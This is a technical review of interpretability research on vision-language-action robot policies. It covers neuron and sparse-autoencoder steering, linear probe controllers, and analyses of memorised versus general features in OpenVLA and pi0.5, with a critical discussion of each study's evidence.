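Attention knockout can show that behaviour depends on a connection between tokens, but not what information passes through it. To find that out, researchers have to interpret directions in the activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this without training an SAE or collecting robot data. They read the meanings of single neurons from the policy's parameters, then held the activations of chosen neurons at fixed values while the policy ran.

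### From a neuron to a list of words

The feed-forward network in each layer produces a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₘ(x)wₘ

Here x is the input vector at a token, fᵢ(x) is the strength of neuron *i* for that input, and wᵢ is the neuron's value vector, which is unrelated to the values in the attention formula. Only the strength varies with the input, so a neuron always moves the residual stream along the same line. OpenVLA has about 352,000 such neurons.

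Häon and colleagues name a neuron by applying the model's last step to the neuron's value vector. In that step, a language model chooses its output by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with one learned vector per vocabulary entry. A value vector has the same length as the residual stream, so it can be scored the same way. If the value vector w is (2, 1) and the vectors for "up", "bowl" and "slow" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the scores are 2, 1 and −2, and "up" ranks first. In OpenVLA, one neuron's top five entries are "up", the action token for 0.428, "Up" and two word fragments. One neuron in π0 has "tough", "strength" and "toughness" near the top of its list, and another has Spanish given names.

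They then group neurons with similar words, either by hand or with a clustering algorithm. The algorithm represents each neuron by a weighted average of the vectors for its top five words, groups neighbouring neurons, and selects the group closest to a target word such as "up". During a rollout, they set every neuron in the group to a constant strength α. If a neuron's strength would have been 0.5 and they hold it at 10, it adds an extra 9.5wᵢ to the residual stream. Holding an SAE feature at a chosen value works the same way, except that the SAE has to learn its directions first.

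### Tests in simulation

Häon and colleagues tested OpenVLA on the ten tasks of LIBERO-10, which they call LIBERO-Long. They built "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 or 20 neurons, held them at strengths between 2 and 20, and ran ten rollouts per task for each setting. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with the fast clusters than with the slow ones, and up to 148.54% further in some settings. This comparison does not show whether the fast clusters sped the arm up or the slow ones held it back, or whether the robot completed more tasks when the gripper moved further.

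All ten matched comparisons were significant at p < 0.001, but the effect sizes ranged from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations, so in at least one setting the fast cluster apparently had no advantage. An effect of 0.09 would not normally be significant with 100 pairs of rollouts, so the test probably counted individual time steps as separate samples, although neighbouring steps in a rollout are very similar. The average difference is therefore more informative than the p-values.

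In a second test, Häon and colleagues compared "up" clusters from different depths. The mean displacement along the Y axis was 0.007 for clusters from the first half of the layers, 0.086 for the second half and 0.098 for clusters drawn from all layers. They take this as a sign that the network represents the meaning of motion mainly in its later layers. But LIBERO's vertical axis is normally z. Unless they relabelled the axes, these numbers measure sideways movement, and the test shows only that late neurons influence the arm more.

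### Tests on a real arm

The real-robot experiments used π0-FAST, although the paper's abstract and a later replication call the policy π0. π0-FAST is a 3-billion-parameter version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, as OpenVLA does, and has no action expert. Its steered neurons are in the same layers that produce the action tokens, whereas neurons in π0's backbone can affect movement only through the action expert's attention to the backbone. Steering that works in one model may therefore not work in the other.

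Häon and colleagues used a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. They fine-tuned one copy of the policy on 75 recordings of the arm putting a toy penguin in a basket, 25 each at a low, medium and high carrying height. They fine-tuned another copy on 120 recordings of the arm putting a toy seal on a plate at three speeds. The training instructions never mentioned height or speed. In each steering test, they held six neurons at a strength of 10. They compared the results with runs that had no steering, runs that held six random neurons at the same strength, and runs that added a word such as "low" to the instruction.

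Over ten rollouts per condition, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest movements. The random neurons made little difference, and changing the instructions had a weaker effect than steering. The "high" and "fast" neurons gave results close to those of the unsteered policy. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy's normal movement may already count as high and fast. That is possible, but the policy was fine-tuned on recordings that included medium heights and speeds, with examples on either side.

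The height test is stronger because the robot carried out the steered movements. In the speed test, the software computed a movement under every condition, but the robot executed only the unsteered one. The speed test therefore shows that steering shortens the next predicted movement in situations the unsteered policy reaches, but not whether a steered robot would complete the task or how slowly it would do so.

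### Why word meanings survive, and where they fail

A network trained to output only movements can still have neurons for "slow". Häon and colleagues drew ten random neurons from each layer of π0 and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 words followed a pattern. The share of interpretable neurons was similar in the two models. When they compared π0-FAST before and after fine-tuning on DROID, a large set of real-robot recordings, nearly all the significant changes in the neurons' top entries involved action tokens.

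One reason neurons keep their word lists after training is that the policy still receives instructions in words and needs to represent them. Another is that training leaves unused neurons mostly unchanged. For example, a neuron for Spanish given names probably has almost no effect on how a robot picks up a toy. Its surviving word list therefore doesn't show whether the policy uses it, and the same could be true of "slow". Settling this requires the steering experiments, which provide reasonable evidence for "low" and "slow" but not for "high" and "fast".

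The word lists also don't fit the group labels neatly. Two of the six neurons in the "low" group have "high" among their top words, and one of these also has "medium", so they may represent height or level in general. The "slow" group includes neurons for "safe", and the "fast" group includes neurons for "risk". Häon and colleagues warn that a cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's effect can change between models and tasks.

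Vocabulary projection can't identify a concept that no single token expresses, such as the gripper being two centimetres left of a handle, though a policy may well represent it. The projection also treats every value vector as if it went straight to the output. That is nearly true in the last layer, but a vector from an early layer passes through many others first, and its effect on them may be unrelated to its nearest words.

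In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models in Simulation*, a Berkeley student report, Roychowdhury, Pagdanganan and colleagues tried to reproduce the method on OpenVLA. They held a "fast" cluster from layer 13 at a constant strength on LIBERO's Spatial suite. The policy succeeded in 1 of 108 steered rollouts and all three unsteered ones. In one steered rollout, the gripper sped up, overshot the plate and repeatedly bumped the bowl. They concluded that steering had "negative or inconsistent effects" and may not transfer reliably between models or tasks.

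There were only three control rollouts, but OpenVLA normally succeeds in most rollouts on this suite, so the steering almost certainly hurt performance. The students did not steer a random cluster at the same strength, so they cannot tell whether the damage came from the "fast" cluster in particular or from making a large disturbance in one layer. They also used a different suite and clustering procedure from the original experiments. The report is a useful warning that steering can ruin a policy, but it is weak evidence against the original results.

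### A direction from contrasting inputs

Instead of looking for a word, a researcher can compare situations in which the policy should do opposite things. Khan, Boskov and colleagues, in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, did this with a policy similar to Magma, which combines an image encoder with the language model Llama 3. They collected pairs of inputs that were alike except that one called for an open gripper and the other for a closed one. They then ran the activations from layer 25 through an existing SAE that other researchers had trained on the language model alone. With z⁺ and z⁻ for the SAE's weights on the two inputs of a pair, the steering vector is the average difference over N pairs:

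v = (1/N) Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)

While the policy ran, Khan and colleagues added αv to the SAE's weights, decoded the result and replaced the original activation with it. In a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate, the gripper stayed open much longer. Feature 4909 contributed strongly, but steering it also changed the activity of many other features. The researchers regard these side effects as the main obstacle to controlling one behaviour at a time.

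The replacement step makes the result harder to interpret. Stevens and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back after an edit, whereas Khan and colleagues leave it out. Khan and colleagues' SAE was trained on text and never fitted to a robot policy, so it may have lost much of the information about the scene. If the baseline ran without the SAE, some of the change could come from this loss. The gripper would also be open if the policy had simply stopped grasping. The experiment covers one behaviour in one simulator, so it is best read as a demonstration that the procedure can work.

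### The smallest correction to a reading

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from labelled examples of the behaviour they want to control. They average the activations of all tokens at a layer into one vector x and fit a linear probe, which they call an observer:

ξ̂ = w·x + b

The reading ξ̂ might be the height to which the robot will lift an object. If it lies inside a target range from ξₘᵢₙ to ξₘₐₓ, the controller does nothing. If it is too high, the controller adds

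u = (ξₘₐₓ − ξ̂) w / ‖w‖²

and if it is too low, ξₘᵢₙ replaces ξₘₐₓ. This is the smallest change that brings the reading to the edge of the range, because any movement at right angles to w makes the change larger without affecting the reading.

Suppose w is (3, 4), b is zero and x is (0.04, 0.02). The reading is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 metres, and the limit is 0.10. Since ‖w‖² is 25, the correction u is −0.10 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.012, −0.016). The new vector is (0.028, 0.004), and its reading is 0.084 + 0.016 = 0.10. The controller adds u to every token, because this is the smallest total change that shifts their average by u. The correction depends on how far the reading is from the limit, unlike a constant push.

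Buurmeijer and colleagues ran the controller on π0.5 in LIBERO and on a real arm. The table gives the percentage of rollouts in which the robot did what they wanted. The first row comes from 100 simulated rollouts per method and the others from 50 on the real arm.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Changed prompt | Neuron clusters | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
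| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Take a banana for a blender, not a fork | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Take a glass bowl for an oven, not a plastic one | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The column for neuron clusters is also a better outside test of Häon and colleagues' method than the student report. The clusters worked well for the glass bowl but made the wine-bottle grasp worse. This fits the limits of vocabulary projection, since grasping a bottle at its base depends on a spatial relation rather than a word like "glass". In another test, the clusters kept the arm's lift below 10 centimetres in about 74% of rollouts but never raised it above 20 centimetres. Similarly, "low" had worked on the UR5 and "high" had not.

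The linear controller kept most of the policy's ability to complete the lifting tasks and added about 1% to the computing time. Clipping the commanded movement also worked well for enforcing lift limits. The controller is more useful for choices that are hard to express as a limit on the arm's position, such as which object to take. But it still needs labelled examples, and Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their observers to rollouts of the unmodified policy. On the mug task, only about seven of the 50 rollouts can have shown the preferred grasp.

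The controller's formula guarantees that every reading falls inside the target range, yet about a quarter of the grasps on the bottle and the mug were still the wrong kind. The policy evidently uses something related to the observer's direction, but other information also affects the grasp.

### What an accurate probe leaves unproved

Earlier studies of OpenVLA trained probes but did not steer the model. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded five successful rollouts of each task in LIBERO's Spatial suite. They trained linear probes on the initial embeddings and all 32 layers to predict whether statements such as "the bowl is on the plate" and "the robot has grasped the bowl" were true. Accuracy was above 90% at most layers. They had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found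 no such order.

Lu and colleagues point out that their tasks were too similar to make a demanding test. Most objects never changed places, and the robot always picked up a black bowl and put it on the plate. They also did not balance the labels, so if a statement is true in 5% of images, a probe that always outputs "false" is 95% accurate.

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the model's activations predict how the scene will change. It uses probes to predict the change in the averaged image embedding over 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Their accuracy is measured by R², the share of the variation a probe explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On the Goal suite, R² rose from 0.11 at one step to 0.52 at 30 steps. Probes on the activations did better than probes given only the current embeddings,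 and the middle layers generally gave the best results.

Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, meaning a representation of how the scene changes in response to actions. A simpler explanation is that the activations represent the task and the next movement, and the probe learns from the recordings how the scene usually changes after that movement. The policy itself would then not need to predict anything. Many of their best probes also received the embeddings along with the activations, so they had more input than the baseline. Averaging over tokens ruled out interventions that might have shown which explanation is right.

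A probe's direction may be useless for steering even when the policy clearly represents the quantity being probed. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe for the height of a white mug to the last layer of OpenVLA-OFT, and it reached an R² of 0.96 on new episodes. They then shifted the activation both ways along the probe's direction and compared the mug's height after the next eight movements. The shift that should have raised the mug left it 2.2 millimetres lower than the opposite shift did. Of the seven quantities they tested, the direction for the current value worked as intended for only two.

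A probable reason is that the current state and the next movement are often opposed. A gripper high above the table usually has to come down next, so activations that indicate a high gripper may also lead to downward movements. Jeong and colleagues got much better results by taking the action into account. They fitted a probe that predicts the mug's height after a given series of movements, then used the policy's output network to find how a change in the activation would alter those movements. Steering along the resulting direction raised the mug by 12.9 millimetres. Across all seven quantities, it had a consistent effect in 138 of 140 test states.

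The same method had a limited effect over a longer movement. Jeong and colleagues steered the gripper towards one of two mugs for 2.4 seconds. When they steered it towards the white mug, which the robot was already approaching, the gripper ended 9 centimetres from the mug instead of 11.8. When they steered it towards the other mug, the path bent that way by a few centimetres, but the robot still headed for the white one.

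## Sparse autoencoders and memorised features in π0.5 and OpenVLA

The steering methods described so far require someone to choose a behaviour in advance and specify it with a word, contrasting inputs or labels. An SAE requires no such choice, but researchers then have to work out what each of its directions represents. Swann and colleagues at Stanford University did this for π0.5 and OpenVLA to find out whether the policies represent events such as a grasp in a form that carries over between scenes, or mainly represent the particular scenes and demonstrations in their training data. They concluded that the large majority of features are specific to the training data and a few are general.

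Swann and colleagues first tried principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which activations vary most. They report on their project page that these directions did not recognisably correspond to tasks, parts of tasks or episodes.

### TopK selection and the auxiliary loss

The SAE described earlier keeps most weights at zero by penalising their size. Swann and colleagues used TopK selection instead, which keeps the *k* largest outputs of the encoder and sets the others to zero:

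z = TopK(Wx + b)

If the encoder produces 0.9, 0.2, 1.4 and 0.7 and *k* is 2, TopK changes the weights to 0.9, 0, 1.4 and 0. The weights it keeps stay at full size, whereas a sparsity penalty would shrink them slightly. These SAEs use a *k* of 100.

It has a problem of its own, however. A feature that never ranks among the 100 largest has no effect on the reconstruction, so training has no reason to change it, and it stays dead. An auxiliary loss gives dead features something to learn. If e = x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the active features miss, the SAE builds a second reconstruction, ê, of this error from up to 512 dead features. Training then minimises

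‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

A dead feature that learns to capture part of the error may later rank among the top 100 for some inputs and come into regular use.

Under the theory of superposition, a layer can represent more quantities than it has coordinates, so separating them requires a dictionary with more features than coordinates. When Swann and colleagues tried wider dictionaries, a larger share of the features died. They settled on one feature per coordinate for π0.5, or 2048 features for a backbone layer and 1024 for an action expert layer. For OpenVLA, they used 2048 features for 4096 coordinates. If superposition is as common as researchers suppose, dictionaries of this size must merge some quantities or leave them out.

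The SAEs cover layers 0, 5, 11 and 17 of both streams in π0.5 and layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 31 of OpenVLA. The team collected activations by running the policies frame by frame on recorded demonstrations, without controlling a robot. The demonstrations comprised 1,693 episodes from 40 LIBERO tasks, 2,000 episodes from DROID with 1,545 different instructions, and, for OpenVLA, 428 episodes from LIBERO's Goal suite. To check that the features were reproducible, the team trained seven SAEs on the same layer from different random starting points. The strongest features in the episode they compared were similar each time.

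### One vector per time step

At each time step, π0.5's backbone processes 768 image tokens and about 20 text tokens. Swann and colleagues averaged all of them into one vector (mean pooling) before training the SAE. They argue that a time step is the natural unit for a robot because it pairs one observation with one action. They also averaged to save storage, since keeping every token for a single layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for the DROID episodes alone.

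Averaging gives little weight to anything that only a few tokens represent. In an average over about 790 tokens, 16 patches showing a bowl contribute 2%, and one instruction word contributes about 0.1%. The table, the walls and the robot usually fill most of the patches, so the average mainly describes the scene as a whole. An SAE trained on such averages could easily find many scene-specific features even if individual tokens also carry general ones. Ahmed and colleagues dispute the conclusion partly for this reason, and Grant and colleagues found that pooling damages the robot's behaviour, as later sections describe.

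According to *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), SAEs that reconstruct one token at a time favour surface-level features, which is an argument for larger units. Swann and colleagues tried a finer division that kept the text tokens separate but still averaged the 256 patches of each camera image into one vector. Some of the resulting features were easy to interpret, such as one that was active at the nouns of the instruction but not at its verbs or at either image. But most were harder to interpret than the pooled features, and fewer than ten per layer seemed general. This experiment can't show what features separate image patches would produce.

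### Four statistics and a classifier

Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many episodes, and memorised if it responds to one episode, one scene or a narrow variant of a task. To sort thousands of features, they compute four statistics on when each one is active.

Episode coverage *c* is the share of all episodes in which a feature is active at least once. The other three measures are averaged over only those episodes. The onset count *o* is the number of onsets in an episode, where an onset is a time step at which the feature switches from inactive to active. The peak activation *a* is the highest weight the feature reaches in an episode. The relative run length ℓ is the average length of an active stretch divided by the length of the episode. In an episode of 160 steps, a feature active at steps 41 to 48 and again at steps 101 to 108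 has two onsets and a relative run length of 8/160, or 0.05.

The team then labelled 30 features by hand, 15 as general and 15 as memorised, and fitted a logistic regression to the four statistics. For LIBERO the result is

P(general) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

s = −4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36ℓ

Suppose a feature has 2.5 onsets per episode, a coverage of 0.99, a peak of 0.4 and a relative run length of 0.1. Then s = −4.20 + 4.73 + 1.78 + 0.21 − 0.04 = 2.48, and the probability that it is general is about 0.92. A feature with one onset per episode, a coverage of 0.02, a peak of 0.5 and a relative run length of 0.8 would have s = −4.20 + 1.89 + 0.04 + 0.26 − 0.29 = −2.30, and a probability of about 0.09.

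The formula makes it hard for a feature that fires once per episode to count as general. Even with full coverage and a run length near zero, its s is only −0.51 plus the small term for the peak, so its probability stays below 0.5 unless the peak is close to 1. Swann and colleagues give the example of feature F1939, which is active at the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, whatever the scene or task, and seems to represent the arm's starting position. Its statistics give a probability of about 0.27, so the classifier counts it as memorised.

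The same rule could affect more useful features, such as one that marks every successful grasp and nothing else. This feature would have one onset in most LIBERO tasks and two in tasks with two objects, or about 1.2 on average if every LIBERO-10 task had two. With full coverage, brief activity and a low peak, its probability would be just under 0.5, so it might count as memorised. A feature that marks both grasping and placing would pass easily.

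The classifier labelled each of the 30 examples correctly when the team fitted it on the other 29. This is limited evidence of its accuracy because the team had checked each feature's onset count, coverage and activation for signs of broad activity before labelling it general by hand, so the classifier was partly reproducing the rule behind the labels. The team also excluded ambiguous features, which are the most likely to cause errors. A more informative test would be to have people who haven't seen the statistics label a random sample of the features classified as memorised.

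### How many features are general

Before counting general features, Swann and colleagues checked how many features had a recognisable meaning. They drew 20 features from each of six layers, two for each pairing of policy and data set, and judged 95 of the 120 interpretable. A feature counted as interpretable if its activity lined up with an identifiable event or visual state. A memorised feature can meet this standard, for example by being active throughout one kitchen scene. The same team chose the criterion and judged the features, and the paper gives no measure of how well independent judges would agree.

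The classifier produced the following counts, which leave out dead features.

| Policy and recordings | Layers | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | backbone 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 98.4% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | backbone 0, 5, 11, 17 | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | backbone 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 94.9% |
| π0.5, DROID | backbone 0, 5, 11, 17 | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 8 | 1,775 | 8 | 99.55% |
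| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0, 8, 16, 24, 31 | 9,389 | 42 | 99.55% |

The table omits the action expert, although the team trained SAEs on it and saw features there that switched on and off with the phases of a movement. It includes backbone layer 17, where steering had no effect on the arm. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that π0.5 discards the output of this layer, the last in the backbone, once it has stored the keys and values that the action expert reads. The features from one of the four layers in the π0.5 totals therefore cannot influence the robot.

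"Memorised" also sounds too narrow, because most features with that label are probably specific to a scene or a task rather than to a single demonstration. If TopK keeps 100 features active at each of the 273,465 LIBERO time steps, the average feature in layer 5 is active at about 13,400 of them. That equals the total length of 83 average episodes, and each LIBERO task has only about 42. Many of these activations may be weak, and a few features that are almost always active raise the average, but a typical feature can still hardly belong to a single demonstration.

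Each feature also counts once in the percentages, however often the policy uses it, so a general feature active in nearly every episode may matter more to the robot's behaviour than hundreds that each appear in one task. Zhou and colleagues documented that the arm tends to reach for an object's old position. This is consistent with a policy dominated by memorised features, but the count alone doesn't show that those features cause it.

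### What some general features respond to

Three LIBERO features from backbone layer 5 are active at different stages of a pick-and-place movement. F128 becomes active when the gripper is above the object before a grasp, and its activation grows as the object moves into the centre of the wrist camera's image. F1129 is active at the grasp and again at the placement, so it has two onsets in a task with one object and four in a task with two. F1902 is active while the arm carries the object, and its activation rises roughly linearly as the gripper approaches the goal. All three appear in more than 99% of episodes, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.89 to 0.92.

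In DROID, F158 activates at transitions between parts of a task, such as reaching an object, acquiring it and approaching the goal. In an episode with eight bottles, it activated 16 times, each time when a bottle came into the wrist camera's view or when the goal plate became visible during a grasp. Another DROID feature, F586, is active when the gripper pinches thin objects such as plate edges and towels, and about half as strongly when the gripper holds wider ones such as cans. This feature may represent how far the gripper is open.

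Some features fall between the two classes. F322 is most active when the robot grasps chess pieces in one office, but it also responds more weakly to chess boards elsewhere. Such a feature combines a memorised scene with something more general, which a binary label doesn't capture.

### Steering with two features

Swann and colleagues tested F128 and F1902 by adding each feature's direction to every token of backbone layer 5, from the tenth time step to the end of a simulated rollout. They steered F128 in three LIBERO tasks: moving a black bowl from a drawer to a plate, turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, and putting a can of soup in a basket. In each task, the arm approached the object it was supposed to pick up, then hovered above it, which matches F128's label, "alignment before a grasp".

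Steering F1902 in the bowl and soup tasks, and in one with a white mug, made the arm skip the grasp and go directly to the goal. In the soup task, the arm also pushed the basket out of the way. A policy that receives a strong signal for "carrying the object to its goal" might well behave like this.

The evidence covers two features and four tasks, and the paper describes what happened without giving rates over repeated rollouts. It also lacks a comparison with random directions of the same size in these tasks. The team steered with randomly chosen dictionary directions only to compare layers, and these moved the gripper most in the first layer of the action expert and much less in the backbone. Steering some memorised features pushed the arm in a fixed direction, while steering others seemed to set off a memorised movement. General disruption is unlikely to explain F128, because an arm that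 had merely lost control would not reliably find the right object first.

Two successes don't show that general features usually work as controls, and Swann and colleagues report that many features with clean activation patterns had little or unpredictable effect when steered. They suggest that later layers may transform the added direction in complicated ways, or that a feature can activate during an event without contributing to the action.

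### Whether small training sets cause memorisation

General features were rarest in OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal, more common in π0.5 on all of LIBERO, and most common in π0.5 on DROID. Swann and colleagues see a clear pattern of larger and more varied fine-tuning data leading to more general features. They recommend treating the percentages as relative, not absolute.

OpenVLA adds little evidence about this pattern because it also differs in architecture and in the relative size of its dictionary. There is also some doubt about which checkpoint the team used. The paper's appendix lists one fine-tuned on the Spatial suite, but states that the Goal recordings match the checkpoint's fine-tuning data. If the policy was fine-tuned on Spatial tasks, its features were responding to tasks outside its fine-tuning data.

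This leaves the comparison between π0.5 on LIBERO and π0.5 on DROID, for which the team fitted two different classifiers. The DROID version uses

s = −1.78 + 0.74o + 2.36c + 0.35a − 1.04ℓ

If a feature fires once per episode in 90% of episodes, with a peak of 0.1 and a relative run length of 0.1, the LIBERO formula gives it a 0.34 probability of being general and the DROID formula gives it 0.73. The same feature would therefore be classified as memorised in one data set and general in the other. Some of the difference between 97.4% and 89.2% may come from this change of threshold. Applying each formula to both sets of features would show how much, without new recordings.

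Separate thresholds may be justified because high coverage is much harder to achieve in varied data. A DROID feature called F1381 is active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid, across metal, glass, paper and plastic lids. But it is active in only 23% of all episodes, and the classifier counts it as memorised. Swann and colleagues cite it as evidence that their method underestimates generality, especially in DROID. They describe it as a feature for grasping lids, although its relative run length of 0.99 means it stays on for almost the entire episode. It may respond to the presence of a lid, which would still be general across scenes.

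The recordings can also make a general feature look memorised. LIBERO's 40 tasks take place in only about 20 visual environments, and some objects appear in very few of them. A feature for such an object would have low coverage and look like a memory of the scene, even if it responded to the object anywhere. A policy could thus learn the same features from either data set, yet those features could appear more memorised on LIBERO because the recordings contain fewer settings in which to observe them generalising.

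The SAE could also contribute to the memorisation. It trains on the same recordings 100 times, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so it may learn directions that reconstruct particular episodes well. Swann and colleagues acknowledge having orders of magnitude less data than similar work on vision-language models. They also trained an SAE on the image encoder, SigLIP, as it was before any robot training, and found denser activity without clear links to events. They take this as evidence that the robot features emerged during fine-tuning, but they compared the patterns by eye in one episode, and SigLIP lacks the language model whose layers they were studying. A better baseline would apply the same classifier to features from π0.5's backbone before robot training, using the same recordings. If most of those features also counted as memorised, fine-tuning couldn't be the main cause.

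### Training time and knowledge insulation

Comparing checkpoints of π0.5 on DROID avoids some of these problems, because the layer and classifier stay the same. As fine-tuning continued, episode coverage fell and relative run length rose, which both point towards memorisation. The base model was trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, and Swann and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made it forget some of what it had learned.

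Another model in the study was trained with knowledge insulation. In ordinary fine-tuning, errors in the action expert's movements change the parameters of both the expert and the backbone. Knowledge insulation prevents these errors from changing the backbone and trains it separately to predict action tokens, so that it retains more of its earlier abilities. The insulated model had higher coverage and shorter runs than the others.

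The differences are small. The median probability of being general was 0.190 after 10,000 training steps, 0.181 after 30,000, 0.179 after 60,000 and 0.181 after 90,000. With knowledge insulation it was 0.206. A rise of about seven percentage points in a feature's coverage, with its other statistics unchanged, would increase its probability from 0.181 to 0.206. The ordinary model's median stayed about the same after 30,000 steps, and the paper doesn't report the variation between repeated training runs needed to judge a gap of this size. With a median near 0.2, the typical feature is well inside the memorised class, so the median gives little information about how many features lie above the threshold.

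Swann and colleagues call this evidence weak and say that it needs confirmation. Knowledge insulation is also limited as an explanation. According to their appendix, both released π0.5 models had been fine-tuned with the method, yet the classifier labelled 97.4% and 89.2% of the models' features as memorised. If the result holds up, its main use would be in training, where a team could track these statistics for an early sign of overfitting without running the robot.

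### Predictive features in world-action models

In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) applied similar labels to a wider group of policies. They compared three VLA models with four world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. A joint world-action model generates the future scene and the actions together. A sequential one generates the future scene first, then derives actions from it. An auxiliary one learns to predict the future scene during training but doesn't predict it when controlling the robot.

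TopK SAEs were trained, with an auxiliary loss, on activations for the current image, the predicted future and the actions, usually from the last layers of each part of the model. General features were split into two classes. A reactive feature responds to what is happening now, such as a grasp or a lift. A predictive feature carries information about a later state or action, for instance by becoming active before the next phase of a task.

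To tell these apart, Mai and colleagues added three statistics to the original four. Future consistency is the cosine similarity between a feature's direction and later activations. Horizon stability measures how often an active feature is still active several steps later. Action predictiveness is the R² of a linear model that predicts upcoming movements from that feature alone. They fitted a three-way classifier to 222 hand-labelled LIBERO features, which reached 90.5% accuracy in cross-validation.

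The table gives the percentage shares for features of the current image on LIBERO. The last column is the average path length of objects the robot should have left alone, so lower is better.

| Policy | Type | Memorised | Reactive | Predictive | Other objects' path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | joint | 83.7 | 13.6 | 2.7 | 0.017 |
| LingBot-VA | sequential | 10.3 | 72.7 | 17.0 | 0.174 |
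| FastWAM | auxiliary | 25.2 | 70.8 | 4.0 | 0.673 |
| VLA-JEPA | auxiliary | 76.0 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 0.036 |
| π0 | VLA | 67.4 | 31.8 | 0.8 | 0.814 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 64.1 | 34.7 | 1.2 | 0.687 |
| X-VLA | VLA | 99.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.736 |

For π0.5 on LIBERO, the share of features classed as memorised is 64.1% here and 97.4% in the Stanford results. The two teams used different layers, labels and classifiers, so both numbers could be right. The gap shows that the share depends heavily on the method, so "97% memorised" shouldn't be quoted as a property of π0.5 itself.

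Mai and colleagues also tested π0.5 on RoboTwin2.0, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks for two-armed robots, and found that 95.5% of its current-image features counted as memorised. If more tasks were enough to produce general features, this share should be lower than on LIBERO. But the researchers again used a separate classifier, and π0.5 succeeded in only 44.3% of RoboTwin rollouts, so the result complicates the Stanford account without refuting it.

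Predictive features are most common in LingBot-VA, where they make up 53.2% of the features of the predicted future. VLA models have almost none. This difference comes partly from how the features were measured. A VLA model generates no future scene, so Mai and colleagues could compare its features only with activations from later in the episode. None of the features they labelled by hand in the three VLA models was predictive, so the classifier had only 18 predictive examples, all from world-action models. They also tested LingBot-VA only on LIBERO-10, and high episode coverage is easier to reach with fewer tasks.

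The new statistics also need caution. Horizon stability is defined as a proportion, so it can't exceed 1, yet the published averages on LIBERO are 23.3 for FastWAM and 27.6 for X-VLA. In a check on FastWAM, shuffling the future states lowered future consistency, as it should, but reversing time barely changed it. The future consistency score may therefore respond to slow changes in the scene as readily as to predictions of what comes next.

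Mai and colleagues suggest that representing the future helps a robot handle the right object and leave others alone, though they describe the evidence as associative. VLA-JEPA fits this idea because it has many predictive features and rarely disturbs other objects. Cosmos Policy fits poorly, since it disturbs other objects least but has few predictive features. Mai and colleagues propose that Cosmos Policy's predictions are spread across complex patterns that an SAE cannot separate.

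More than four fifths of Cosmos Policy's current-image features count as memorised, yet the policy succeeds in 98% of LIBERO rollouts and barely touches the wrong objects. FastWAM has far fewer memorised features and moves other objects almost as much as π0.5 does. LIBERO can't be used to determine whether memorised features make a policy brittle, because its test scenes closely match the training scenes, so memorisation helps a policy succeed. Running these seven policies with objects moved to new positions would show whether those with more memorised features fail more often.

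## Naming sparse features by events in the robot's movement

Researchers usually name a language model's features by reading the texts that activate them most. If a feature's strongest examples all come from legal documents, they give it a label such as "legal language". A feature in a robot policy is active at moments in a movement, so someone has to watch video to find out what those moments have in common, which Swann and colleagues did by hand.

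People who look only at the examples that activate a feature most strongly can find a pattern that its other examples do not share. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) measured how well written descriptions of features predicted their activity on fragments of text. The scores were clearly lower on random fragments alone than on a mixture that included the strongest examples. Robot video makes the problem worse because many things happen at once. When a gripper closes on a bowl, the arm stops, the fingers move, and the bowl fills the wrist camera's image. A feature active at that moment could be responding to any of these.

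Jin and colleagues reverse the usual order by first finding recurring events in the robot's movement, without using the SAE, and then looking for features whose activity changes at those events.

### From a movement to an event

Automatic Waypoint Extraction is a program that looks for the fewest points on the gripper's path such that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. If the gripper moves down to a bowl, closes and lifts it, one point falls at the sharp corner where the arm stops descending and starts to rise. Jin and colleagues call the selected points keyframes. They found about four per rollout on three LIBERO suites and six or seven on LIBERO-10.

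The program uses only the gripper's position, so it detects the grasp from the arm's change of direction, not from the fingers closing. Jin and colleagues point out that it misses events that don't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping.

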